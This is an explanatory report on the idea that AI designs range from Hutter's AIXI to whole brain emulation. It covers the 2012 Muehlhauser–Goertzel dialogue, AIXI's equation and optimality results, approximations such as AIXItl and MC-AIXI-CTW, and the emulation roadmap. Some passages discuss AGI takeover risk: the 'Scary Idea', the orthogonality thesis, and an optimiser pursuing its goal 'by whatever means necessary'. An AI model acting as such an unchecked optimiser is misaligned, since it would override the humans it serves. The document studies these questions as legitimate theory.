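# The range of AI agent designs between AIXI and whole brain emulation

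## The idea of a range from AIXI to brain emulation

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that learns about an unknown world from what it observes and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. In his introduction to the *Marcus Hutter* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman traced AIXI to three older bodies of work: Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it; Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that gives shorter programs more weight; and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculation exactly.

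A whole brain emulation would be software that simulates a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has made one of a human brain, and researchers disagree about how much detail it would need. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists possible levels of detail, from a map of the connections between neurons to a simulation of molecules. The physicist Richard Jones thinks simulating molecules is necessary but infeasible.

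Hutter arrived at AIXI by defining success and working out what an agent would have to do to achieve it, without asking how any animal thinks. The makers of a whole brain emulation would instead copy one brain, perhaps without understanding why it works. In 2012 a commenter on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, suggested that other AI projects aim at points between the two. The gradation claim, as this report calls it, is that AI designs lie on a range with AIXI at one end and whole brain emulation at the other. No canonical paper sets out the claim, so anyone assessing it must first decide what it means.

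### Basic notions

An agent is anything that takes in observations and produces actions. For example, a greenhouse controller might read the temperature each hour, then open or shut a vent. An agent's history is the list of everything it has observed and done so far, and its policy is the rule that determines its next action from any history. A policy can be written as a function π, where π(h) = a means that the agent takes action a after history h. If the agent acts partly at random, its policy gives a probability for each action instead.

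An agent design specifies how a system turns what it observes into what it does. Someone may write it by hand, train it from data or copy it from a brain. Two designs can share a policy and still differ inside. For example, a table that lists the right action for every history and a program that computes the action each time would behave identically. The design space is the set of all possible agent designs, including those nobody would want to build.

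A reward is a number that the agent receives as it runs, such as the reading of a scale that weighs each day's tomatoes. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, whether or not the agent receives any signal about them. If the agent presses on the scale, its reward goes up, but a utility function defined over actual tomatoes gives the same value as before. AIXI maximises reward, whereas the ideal chooser of decision theory maximises expected utility. For each action, the ideal chooser multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total.

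A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to hypotheses about its world before it has any evidence. AIXI uses the universal prior, in which each hypothesis is a program and each extra bit of program length halves the weight. A program three bits shorter than another therefore starts with odds of 8 to 1 in its favour. If the agent then sees something 16 times as likely under the longer program as under the shorter one, Bayes' rule multiplies the longer program's odds of 1 to 8 by 16, which makes them 2 to 1.

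A world model is what the agent uses to predict its next observation from its history and a proposed action. AIXI's world model is a weighted mixture of all the programs it considers. A trained network may have a single model that nobody explicitly specified, and a thermostat has a policy but no world model.

Every agent that anyone can build has limited computation. If the greenhouse controller has two actions and two possible readings per hour, each extra hour of planning multiplies the number of possible futures by four. Planning twenty hours ahead gives 4²⁰ futures, or about 1.1 trillion. AIXI's definition sets no limit on computation, but a real agent such as a brain has to act without considering most of these futures, so it relies on guesses, habits or learned shortcuts.

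### The Muehlhauser–Goertzel dialogue

One of the main disputes in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a written exchange that ran from January to March 2012, was how much a theory that assumes unlimited computation can teach people who have to build a system. Luke Muehlhauser was executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Ben Goertzel chaired the AGI company Novamente and had founded the AGI conference series. The exchange was part of a set of interviews that also included Pei Wang and Bill Hibbard (Muehlhauser, 2012, *Muehlhauser Interview Series On AGI*).

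Muehlhauser opened by asking whether Goertzel rejected the laws of logic, probability theory and decision theory. Goertzel did not, but he doubted how widely they apply, and he criticized the two best-known arguments that probability theory is the correct way to reason under uncertainty. One starts from Cox's axioms, a short list of conditions on degrees of belief that only probability theory satisfies. The other is the Dutch book argument, associated with Bruno de Finetti. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6 will pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and collect $1 whether or not it rains. Someone whose beliefs obey the laws of probability can't be exploited in this way.

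Goertzel called both arguments beautiful mathematics but said they rest on assumptions that no real mind meets. One of Cox's conditions is, roughly, that different routes to the same conclusion must give the same estimate. A person who estimates the number of bicycles in a city from its households, and then from its repair shops, will get two different numbers. To guarantee agreement in every such case, a mind would have to follow every route from its evidence to its conclusions. Goertzel argued that only a mind with arbitrarily much computing power could do this.

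Muehlhauser replied the next day that of course nobody has infinite computing power. He argued that probability theory is an ideal that finite beings can approximate, and that science beats faith and tradition because it approximates the ideal more closely. He asked himself how he would program an AI to build the most accurate model of reality, and answered that he would use computable approximations of Solomonoff induction and Bayesian decision theory (maximising expected utility, with probabilities updated by Bayes' rule).

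A week later Goertzel made what seems the better point in this part of the exchange. He said that no theorem establishes the best way to reason when computing resources are extremely restricted, so believing that a finite mind should explicitly use the rules of probability is an act of faith. An agent with one second to act may well do worse by spending that second on exact updating over ten hypotheses than by following a good habit. Still, the lack of a proof for one method is not evidence for another, and Goertzel had no theorem for his view either. Muehlhauser agreed that no machine would use Solomonoff induction itself, which is not computable, and said he had meant only that it is provably optimal given infinite computation, for which he cited AIXI. He gave no reason to think that the best method with infinite computation resembles the best method when computation is scarce.

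The two men's practical plans were closer than their philosophies. Goertzel's OpenCog was a cognitive architecture, a system that joins separate modules for memory, inference, learning and choice of action. Its tools included a reasoning engine based on probability and a component that learned small programs with a preference for short ones, a preference he took from the theory of Solomonoff induction. He expected that, if the design was right, the finished system would have a childlike mind, and that teaching it would matter as much as programming it. He admired the attempts of Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and their students to build on the formal theory directly, but thought these attempts were unlikely to lead to a powerful AGI.

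In March, Goertzel complained about what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of how to make it friendly to humans would almost certainly destroy them. He recalled that Anna Salamon, who shared the institute's view, had defended the idea in a guest lecture at Rutgers University in 2010 by saying that a mind picked at random from "mind space" had effectively no chance of being friendly. He objected that nobody proposes to build a random mind. He and others proposed to build one with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care and bring it into society. It would be more inclined than humans are to choose its actions rationally according to its goals. Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea that satisfied him, but he did not respond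 to the remark about random minds.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel's disagreement hardened in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). Muehlhauser had cited a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that contains the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Goertzel allowed that this might be true in principle but questioned why that mattered. He proposed instead an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that intelligence and goals are highly correlated in the actual world. Muehlhauser then suggested replacing the word "intelligence" with "optimization power", meaning an agent's ability to push the world towards whatever it prefers. A machine with great optimization power and the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, would be very good at solving it by whatever means necessary. Goertzel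 compared this to a dog's view of a human as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate but leaves out most of what humans do. AIXI is an optimiser by definition, but Goertzel doubted that the term would usefully describe a superhuman mind.

### The comment and the replies to it

The gradation claim comes from a reader's comment on the first part of Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue. The commenter thought the observation was worth restating and used it to explain why the two camps misunderstood each other. According to the commenter, people on LessWrong tend to think of every AGI as essentially a computer program, while people who think like Goertzel regard at least some AGIs as partly like persons. The friendly AI that LessWrong wanted would consist of machine learning algorithms and a universal prior on top of a sound decision theory. Goertzel's would be roughly half program-like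 and half person-like, which fairly summarizes his own description of a human-like architecture with more than human devotion to its goals.

The commenter added that it is easy to imagine "a gradation between AIXI and whole brain emulations". Goertzel's side wanted to build something between the two, while LessWrong's side wanted an AI "even more AIXI-like than AIXI is", meaning one with firmer formal foundations.

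If a design can be more AIXI-like than AIXI, as that last phrase suggests, then AIXI is not the end of the range, and designs along it must differ in something like formal rigour instead of closeness to Hutter's agent. Firmer foundations might involve correcting a fault described in *The Problem with AIXI*. Solomonoff induction is "Cartesian", meaning that it treats the reasoner as standing outside the world it reasons about, whereas any computable approximation of AIXI would be a physical object that its surroundings could alter. A theory that corrected this fault would be better founded than AIXI, but it would also describe something that is part of its world, as a brain is, and so in this respect would be closer to brain emulation.

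The commenter had little trust in AIXI. They argued that it was too early to treat AIXI as the definition of intelligence, because nobody knew whether an AI that approximated it would even be intelligent. They added that "modern decision theory" suggested Bayesian reasoning is fundamental only in certain cases. One reader found the first half useful but objected that "modern decision theory" is not a very specific citation. The commenter then cited LessWrong's wiki and a post by Wei Dai.

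Another reader accepted the labels but treated person-likeness as several properties, of which a designer may want only some. This reader wanted a powerful AI to be person-like in its awareness of what humans want, but not in its inductive biases (the leanings by which a learner goes beyond its data) or its moral intuitions, which in humans are often incoherent.

Participants disagreed most sharply about where an AI's values would come from. The original comment had accused LessWrong of assuming, without much argument, that person-like AIs would turn out not to be person-like enough. One participant then accused LessWrong of circular reasoning. In this participant's account, people who picture an AI as fundamentally unlike a person conclude that someone must add human values to it, while people who picture it as human-like expect it to have those values inherently or acquire them naturally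 through interaction. Someone answered that the reasoning wasn't circular, because humans are only a subset of persons and an AI could therefore be a person without having human values. They added that thinking of an AI as human-like does not make it so. The first participant replied that Goertzel was not proposing non-human persons, and that a design based on human-like principles will probably come out human-like unless something goes wrong. The response was that if something is very likely to go wrong, the design probably won't come out human-like.

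That retort identifies the right problem. The charge of circularity rightly objects to arguing from a picture, but both sides argued that way, and neither picture shows how often a half-human design would produce a half-human agent. Another participant dismissed the description of LessWrong's views as a straw man, without saying what a fair description would be.

Elsewhere in the thread, someone tried to reconstruct Goertzel's side of the argument. On this account, human brains look like a collection of learning algorithms and special-purpose modules, yet they ended up somewhat friendly and given to unexpected pursuits such as painting, which AIXI presumably would not. But AIXI is unproven, and anyone building an approximation of it would have to use brain-like learning algorithms. If this is right, trying to build AIXI would lead to a design closer to the brain emulation end of the range.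 A sceptic pointed out that the evidence for such friendliness was that it had happened once. The joking reply was an admittedly naive calculation using Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success after s successes in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2). One success in one trial gives two thirds. Since the formula gives the same result for one success in one trial of anything, the calculation also supports the sceptic's point.

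### Three assertions in one

The gradation claim contains three propositions, and someone could accept any one of them while doubting another. The participants argued as if it contained only one.

One assumption behind the idea of a range is that the designs can be ordered. For any two designs, it must be possible to say which is nearer to AIXI, and the answers must be consistent. If x is nearer than y, and y is nearer than z, then x must be nearer than z. Suppose one design learns by a formal rule but pursues goals copied from a person, while another has a human-like architecture but pursues a utility function written by hand. To say which is closer to an emulation, someone has to decide how much weight to give learning relative to goals. The same problem arises in placing a design that has human awareness but not human biases.

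Ordering the designs also does not guarantee that their properties change gradually along the range, so neighbouring designs may behave differently. Samples of water can be ordered by temperature, for example, but water freezes abruptly at one temperature. Similarly, an AI's tendency to keep the values its makers gave it might hold over a long stretch of the range and then disappear after a small change in design.

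The remaining claim is that the ends of the range are informative about the middle. This claim matters most in practice, because Muehlhauser reasoned about future AI largely from what an ideal optimiser would do, and Goertzel largely from how human children turn out. Both kinds of reasoning can fail even if the range is perfectly gradual. Let d be a design's position, with 0 for AIXI and 1 for an emulation, and suppose that some danger varies as 4d(1 − d). The danger changes smoothly, but it is zero at both ends and reaches its maximum of 1 halfway between them. To infer a property of the middle from the ends, one needs a further reason to think that the property changes in only one direction along the range.

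An endpoint of the range can also be informative even if the designs have no order. By construction, no policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI's when the average is taken over environments using AIXI's own weights. This bound applies to every design, including brains, and doesn't depend on placing the designs along a line.

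## AIXI and its computable approximations

Hutter's agent runs in cycles. In cycle t it takes an action aₜ, then receives an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its choice of action as follows, where the square brackets show what each symbol ranges over:

aₜ = arg max[aₜ] Σ[oₜrₜ] … max[aₜ₊ₘ] Σ[oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ] (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) × Σ[q] 2^(−ℓ(q))

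The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each program q is a hypothesis about the world that takes the actions a₁ to aₜ₊ₘ and outputs observations and rewards. It runs on a reference machine U, a universal Turing machine, which is an idealized computer that can run any program. The program's length in bits is ℓ(q), and its weight in the universal prior is 2^(−ℓ(q)). The last sum includes q only if U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ, meaning its output matches everything the agent has already seen and the particular future under consideration. AIXI therefore learns by dropping programs whose output contradicts the observations and rewards it has received.

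The round brackets contain the total reward from the present cycle to m cycles ahead. To their left, each Σ sums over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the best action given what the agent would have seen by then. The arg max at the front returns the first action of the best plan. These programs are deterministic, but an equivalent form of the equation uses probabilistic environments, so AIXI can also deal with chance.

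*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents AIXI as both a definition of the AI problem and a solution to it. Hutter pointed out that unlimited computation would make it trivial to play perfect chess but not to drive a car, because it is hard even to say exactly what problem a driver solves.

### A worked example

Suppose only two programs fit the agent's history, one 2 bits long and one 4 bits long. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, and dividing both by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. The equation leaves out this division because it doesn't affect the agent's decisions. Action a gives a reward of 1 if the short program describes the world and 0 if the long one does. Action b gives 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

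With one step to go, action a has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and b has 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. With two steps to go, the agent also learns from the first reward which program is right. If it starts with a, it gets 1 with probability 0.8 and repeats a for a total of 2, or gets 0 with probability 0.2 and switches to b for a total of 1, which averages 1.8. Starting with b gives totals of 1.5 and 2 with the same probabilities, which averages 1.6.

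If we add an action c that gives a reward of 0.7 in either world, c beats b with one step to go. With two steps to go, c is the worst first action, because the agent learns nothing from its reward. The agent gets 0.7, then 0.8 on average from a, for a total of 1.5. AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. It gathers information when, by its equation, the expected gain in later reward outweighs the reward given up to get it.

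### What the optimality results cover

Veness and colleagues adapt a proof of Hutter's to bound the error of AIXI's world model. The squared differences between its predicted probabilities and the true ones have an expected total, over all cycles, of at most K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment. If that program is 100 bits long, the expected total is at most about 69 however long the agent runs, so the errors must eventually become negligible.

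This bound applies to the actions the agent actually takes. Suppose AIXI runs a greenhouse with a new valve. Venting as usual earns a reward of 0.6 per cycle. AIXI gives a total weight of 0.1 to worlds in which opening the valve permanently raises the reward to 1 per cycle, and 0.9 to worlds in which it floods the building and ends all reward. Opening the valve therefore has an expected reward of only 0.1 per cycle, so AIXI leaves it shut. Because it then learns nothing about the valve, it may never open it, even if the valve is harmless.

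For this reason, the results about reward are weaker than the results about prediction. Hutter argued in 2003 that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", and one of his arguments was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include everything computable. If two policies act differently at some point, one environment rewards only the first policy's action and another rewards only the second's, so neither policy does at least as well as the other in every environment.

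A more useful property is self-optimisation. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its long-run average reward approaches the best possible in each of them. Hutter proved that if any policy has this property for a class, then so does the version of AIXI restricted to that class. No policy has it for the class of all computable environments, because in some of these a single early mistake permanently limits the reward an agent can get. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. No policy can do well both in the environment where the left door is the good one and in the environment where the right door is.

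AIXI does not always learn to act near-optimally. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that applies to all deterministic policies, including AIXI. With rewards between 0 and 1, and for any tolerance below 1/4, no such policy gets within that tolerance of the best achievable value and stays there in every computable environment.

No computer can run AIXI. Completing the last sum in its equation would require identifying the programs that run forever without producing any output, and no general method can do that. A computer could keep improving its estimate of the sum, but there would be no way to tell how far off the estimate was.

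### One agent for each reference machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, much as a message's length depends on the language. This hardly matters for prediction in the long run. A c-bit translator that lets one machine run another's programs adds at most c bits to the length of any program and at most c ln 2 to the bound on AIXI's prediction errors.

Leike and Hutter showed that no such theorem can hold for AIXI's actions. In the example above, suppose another machine needs 4 bits for the first program and 2 for the second. The weights become 0.2 and 0.8, action a is worth 0.2 and action b 0.9, and AIXI starts with b instead of a. AIXI can then identify the correct program from the first reward. In the greenhouse example, however, the choice of machine could determine whether the agent ever opens the valve.

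Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes three machines on which AIXI or an approximation of it goes badly wrong. One of them, for an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, produces what he calls the indifference prior. The machine treats the first few bits of each program as instructions for swapping the agent's actions before the rest of the program reads them. In the one-step example, half the weight goes to worlds where a counts as a, and half to worlds where a counts as b. Both actions are then worth 0.7, the average of 0.8 and 0.6. Every policy is optimal for such an agent, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

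The dogmatic prior is worse because it makes AIXI follow any computable policy that the machine's designer chooses, as long as the expected future reward doesn't fall too close to zero. For example, the prior might put 99% of its weight on a world that looks exactly like the real one while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives no further reward once it departs. The expected reward for departing is then at most 0.01 per cycle, even if every other world gives the maximum reward of 1. The agent follows the policy whenever doing so has a higher expected reward than that, and while it does, it never sees evidence that departing wouldn't end its rewards.

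These results also affect the best-known measure of machine intelligence based on AIXI. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI gets the top score if the same universal Turing machine defines both the agent and the test. Leike and Hutter showed that with a different machine for the test, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any given computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

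"AIXI" therefore names a family of agents, one for each reference machine, so a complete prediction about what AIXI would do must either hold for the whole family or specify the machine. This matters for the gradation claim because a brain emulation running on a computer is itself a computable policy, and some member of the AIXI family would act just as the emulation does as long as its expected rewards did not fall too low. That member's reference machine would be contrived, which is a fair objection to choosing it, but there is no accepted test for which machines are natural, and Leike and Hutter describe the choice as a long-standing open question.

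### An agent outside its world

AIXI and its environment exchange only actions, observations and rewards. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the buttons and doesn't think that the game is computing him. Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* and Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's work on embedded agency object that such an agent cannot represent its own destruction. Each max in the equation presupposes that AIXI will still be there to choose, even if one of its earlier actions was to cut its own power cable.

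Hutter replies that experience can teach the agent what it needs to know. Suppose a robot loses reward whenever it scrapes its casing. Programs in which damage leads to low reward will remain in its mixture, and it will avoid heavier damage too, without any concept of death. This seems right for dangers that give some warning. But a robot that has never lost power has no direct evidence about what happens when it does, and it can't learn from the first power loss. Its behaviour depends on which of the remaining programs are shorter, and so partly on the reference machine.

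Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which a reward in cycle t is multiplied by 2^(−t). A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time the world ends before the agent receives it. Always taking the safe action has an expected value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, while always taking the risky one has an expected value of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, so an agent with this model would choose the safe action.

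The choice depends on death counting as a reward of zero. Subtracting 3 from both rewards would make no difference in a world that never ended, but here it makes playing safe worth −2 and taking the risk worth −1/3, so the agent now prefers to die sooner. Wyeth and Hutter also know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. A program that gets stuck in a loop isn't evidence of a falling anvil, and they think it equally natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. So the original objection is too strong if it means that AIXI cannot represent its own death at all, but nothing ensures that AIXI gives it a sensible probability.

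### Theories more AIXI-like than AIXI

A deeper problem is that AIXI considers only computable worlds but is not itself computable, so none of the worlds it considers contains AIXI. Several theorists have tried to correct this while keeping the formal style, and the 2012 commenter's phrase "even more AIXI-like than AIXI" could refer to such attempts.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in embedding the agent in its environment. In the most extreme version of their 2012 theory, space-time embedded intelligence, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

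They are more enthusiastic about reflective oracles, which came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Muehlhauser's Singularity Institute. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will probably output, even if the program consults the oracle itself. A program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random in such cases, so that the program outputs 0 half the time and 1 half the time. A version of AIXI with access to such an oracle is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so those worlds can include the agent and others like it.

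At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means a program can keep revising its guess at each answer until it settles on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has settled. No one has shown that AIXI is limit-computable. But an agent that uses this oracle still has unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own code.

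They also examined what they consider the most obvious repair, which they call joint AIXI. It uses the universal prior to predict the entire history, including the agent's own actions, as if a single process generated all of it. Even in perhaps the simplest possible world, which just returns each action to the agent as its next percept, joint AIXI's predictions never become reliable for some sequences of actions, whereas AIXI's do. The proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and joint AIXI might never pick them itself, so it remains open whether the agent would fail in practice. Joint AIXI does learn any deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

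An agent that predicts its own actions may also behave differently from AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) uses reflective oracles to define agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent. In one example, such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that treats the copy's move as fixed will defect, because defecting scores higher whichever move the copy makes. The embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence about the copy's, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. The universal prior encourages this reasoning because a universe that runs one program twice has a shorter description than one that runs two unrelated programs.

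Kim and Lee instead removed AIXI's world model. For each available action, their agent AIQI predicts how much reward it will collect over the next H cycles if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. It picks the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random. Like AIXI, it predicts using a weighted mixture of hypotheses, but these are about its own future rewards instead of the world. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can get within any chosen tolerance of the best achievable value and stay there, provided that one of its hypotheses is correct. AIXI has no such guarantee. The condition is hard to meet because the correct hypothesis depends on AIQI's own behavior, but reflective oracles provide a way to do so.

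In exchange, AIQI is worse at learning from other agents. Kim and Lee construct a game in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for making one special move every time, 0 for starting with the special move but later making a different one, and a small, safe reward, say 0.3, for starting with any other move. If AIQI learns from a clumsy player who completes only 15% of the runs he starts with the special move, it predicts a reward of 0.15 for that move and takes the safe 0.3 instead. AIXI would work out the rules from the same record and get 1.

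AIQI is stronger than AIXI in one respect and weaker in another, and it is closer to everyday reinforcement learning, where methods without a world model dominate. If these theories are all "more AIXI-like than AIXI", the phrase doesn't describe a single direction.

### AIXItl

Hutter's own computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, limits each candidate program to l bits and t computing steps per cycle. In each cycle it runs every program within those limits, and each outputs an action and an estimate of that action's value. AIXItl accepts an estimate only if it has a proof that the program doesn't overestimate, then takes the action with the highest accepted estimate. Hutter says that AIXItl is effectively more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits.

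The computation time per cycle is of the order t · 2^l, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the maximum number of steps each program can run per cycle. If l is 100, about as much information as twelve typed characters, and t is 1,000, one action takes about 1.27 × 10³³ steps, ignoring constant factors. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40 million years. Increasing l by ten bits would multiply this time by 1,024.

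AIXItl keeps a form of AIXI's optimality, but only relative to programs within its limits whose value it can prove. It excludes any program without such a proof, however well the program performs. Like AIXI, it also depends on the choice of reference machine, and the third of Leike's bad priors, the Gödel prior, prevents it from taking any action.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, which they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. It keeps the form of AIXI's equation but replaces both of the computationally demanding parts. Context tree weighting (CTW) replaces the sum over all programs, and a Monte Carlo search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all, replaces the alternating max and Σ.

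CTW converts the agent's history into a string of bits and predicts the next bit from those just before it. Its hypotheses are trees that specify how many preceding bits to use. One tree might use none, while another might use the last bit and, if that was 0, the bit before it as well. With a maximum depth of 3, the code for the first tree takes 1 bit and the code for the second takes 5, so their prior weights are 1/2 and 1/32. Like the universal prior, this favors simpler hypotheses, but over a much smaller set. For each context, meaning the preceding bits that a tree uses, CTW counts the zeros and ones that have followed. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), which is 0.7 for one zero and three ones.

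Averaging over the trees one at a time would take on the order of 2^(2^D) operations for depth D, or about 4 billion for a depth of 5. CTW computes the exact average in a number of operations proportional to D. At each branching point, the formula in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) gives half the weight to the prediction that ignores earlier bits and half to the product of the predictions from the two branches below.

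The search simulates possible futures with this model and stores them in a tree. Each simulation follows the tree to its edge, adds a node, plays random moves up to a fixed horizon and updates the average reward of every node it passed through. At each node, the search picks the action with the highest total of average reward (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) plus a bonus of C√((log T)/Tₐ), where T counts visits to the node, Tₐ counts trials of the action and C controls how much the search explores. If C is 1 and one action has averaged 0.6 over 90 trials and another 0.5 over 10, their totals are 0.83 and 1.18, so the search tries the second action next. As simulations accumulate, the estimates converge to the values that an exhaustive search of the model would find.

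Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. The table shows the resources it needed for near-optimal play on eight of them and its average reward per cycle. The last column gives the score with the same learned model but a simpler planner, which averages random continuations of each first move without building a tree.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Score | Score with simpler planner |
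|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
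| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock whenever it has just won with rock, and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent's rock wins, which loses nothing on average against random play, and then to play paper. This earns 0.25 per round, which is exactly what the agent scored. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the second player can average at most 1/18, or about 0.06, against a perfect opponent. In Extended Tiger, the agent must listen for a tiger while seated, then stand up and open the door without the tiger. Only the tree search could plan that far ahead. On most of the other problems the simpler planner did about as well, so the good scores are mainly evidence for the learning method.

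The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes dithered in long corridors. Its predictions depended on fewer than four past moves, because each cycle took up 26 bits and the trees went back only 96 bits. The agent matched or beat two rival learning algorithms wherever the researchers compared them, though the tests covered a far narrower range of environments than AIXI's definition does.

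MC-AIXI-CTW keeps AIXI's guarantees only for a narrow class of worlds. Its predictions converge to the truth if the world's rules never change and depend only on a limited stretch of recent history. If the agent can also recover from every mistake, its average reward should approach the best possible, although Veness and colleagues admit that the argument for this isn't completely rigorous. The agent isn't universal like AIXI, because it can never learn a rule that depends on events beyond its memory. It also loses most of AIXI's ability to judge when exploring is worthwhile, because it can't plan far enough ahead to see the benefits. The researchers had it act at random some of the time while it learned, and set its memory, planning horizon and rate of exploration separately for each problem.

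Kim and Lee recently compared MC-AIXI-CTW with a version of AIQI that also uses context trees, on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. AIQI did better in all three for the same running time because it does not search. However, MC-AIXI-CTW ran only 200 simulations per move in rock-paper-scissors, but had needed 5,000 for near-optimal play. On the grid, Kim and Lee cut the number from the 500 it had needed to 40 to keep the running time manageable. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play all three games optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

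## Whole brain emulation and its simplified forms

Hutter could define AIXI with one equation because AIXI doesn't have to resemble anything that exists. A definition of whole brain emulation must specify what counts as matching an existing brain. Researchers still use the definition from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*.

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The paper describes a system as having a state x(t) that changes according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input. Its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model simulates the system if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the system if it also follows the same rule f, apart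 from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A table that lists the right action for every history therefore simulates the program that computes those actions, but doesn't emulate it. Likewise, the member of the AIXI family that acts just as a brain emulation does would not itself be an emulation.

No model of a brain is likely to meet the strict version of this definition. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in their starting state eventually grows into quite different activity. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. If a woman hesitates between two cafés, her emulation may choose a different one than she does, but over many such choices it should behave as she plausibly would.

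A model can also reproduce brain activity without copying a particular individual's brain. In the roadmap's terms, a functional brain emulation produces activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep, and a species-generic emulation has the species' full range of behaviour and learning. An individual emulation's activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's, and it keeps most of the original's memories and skills, so that an owner should recognise an emulation of their dog, for example.

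### Scanning, translating and running

Present methods of scanning a brain destroy it. A laboratory fixes the brain chemically, cuts it into sections tens of nanometres thick and images each section with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another).

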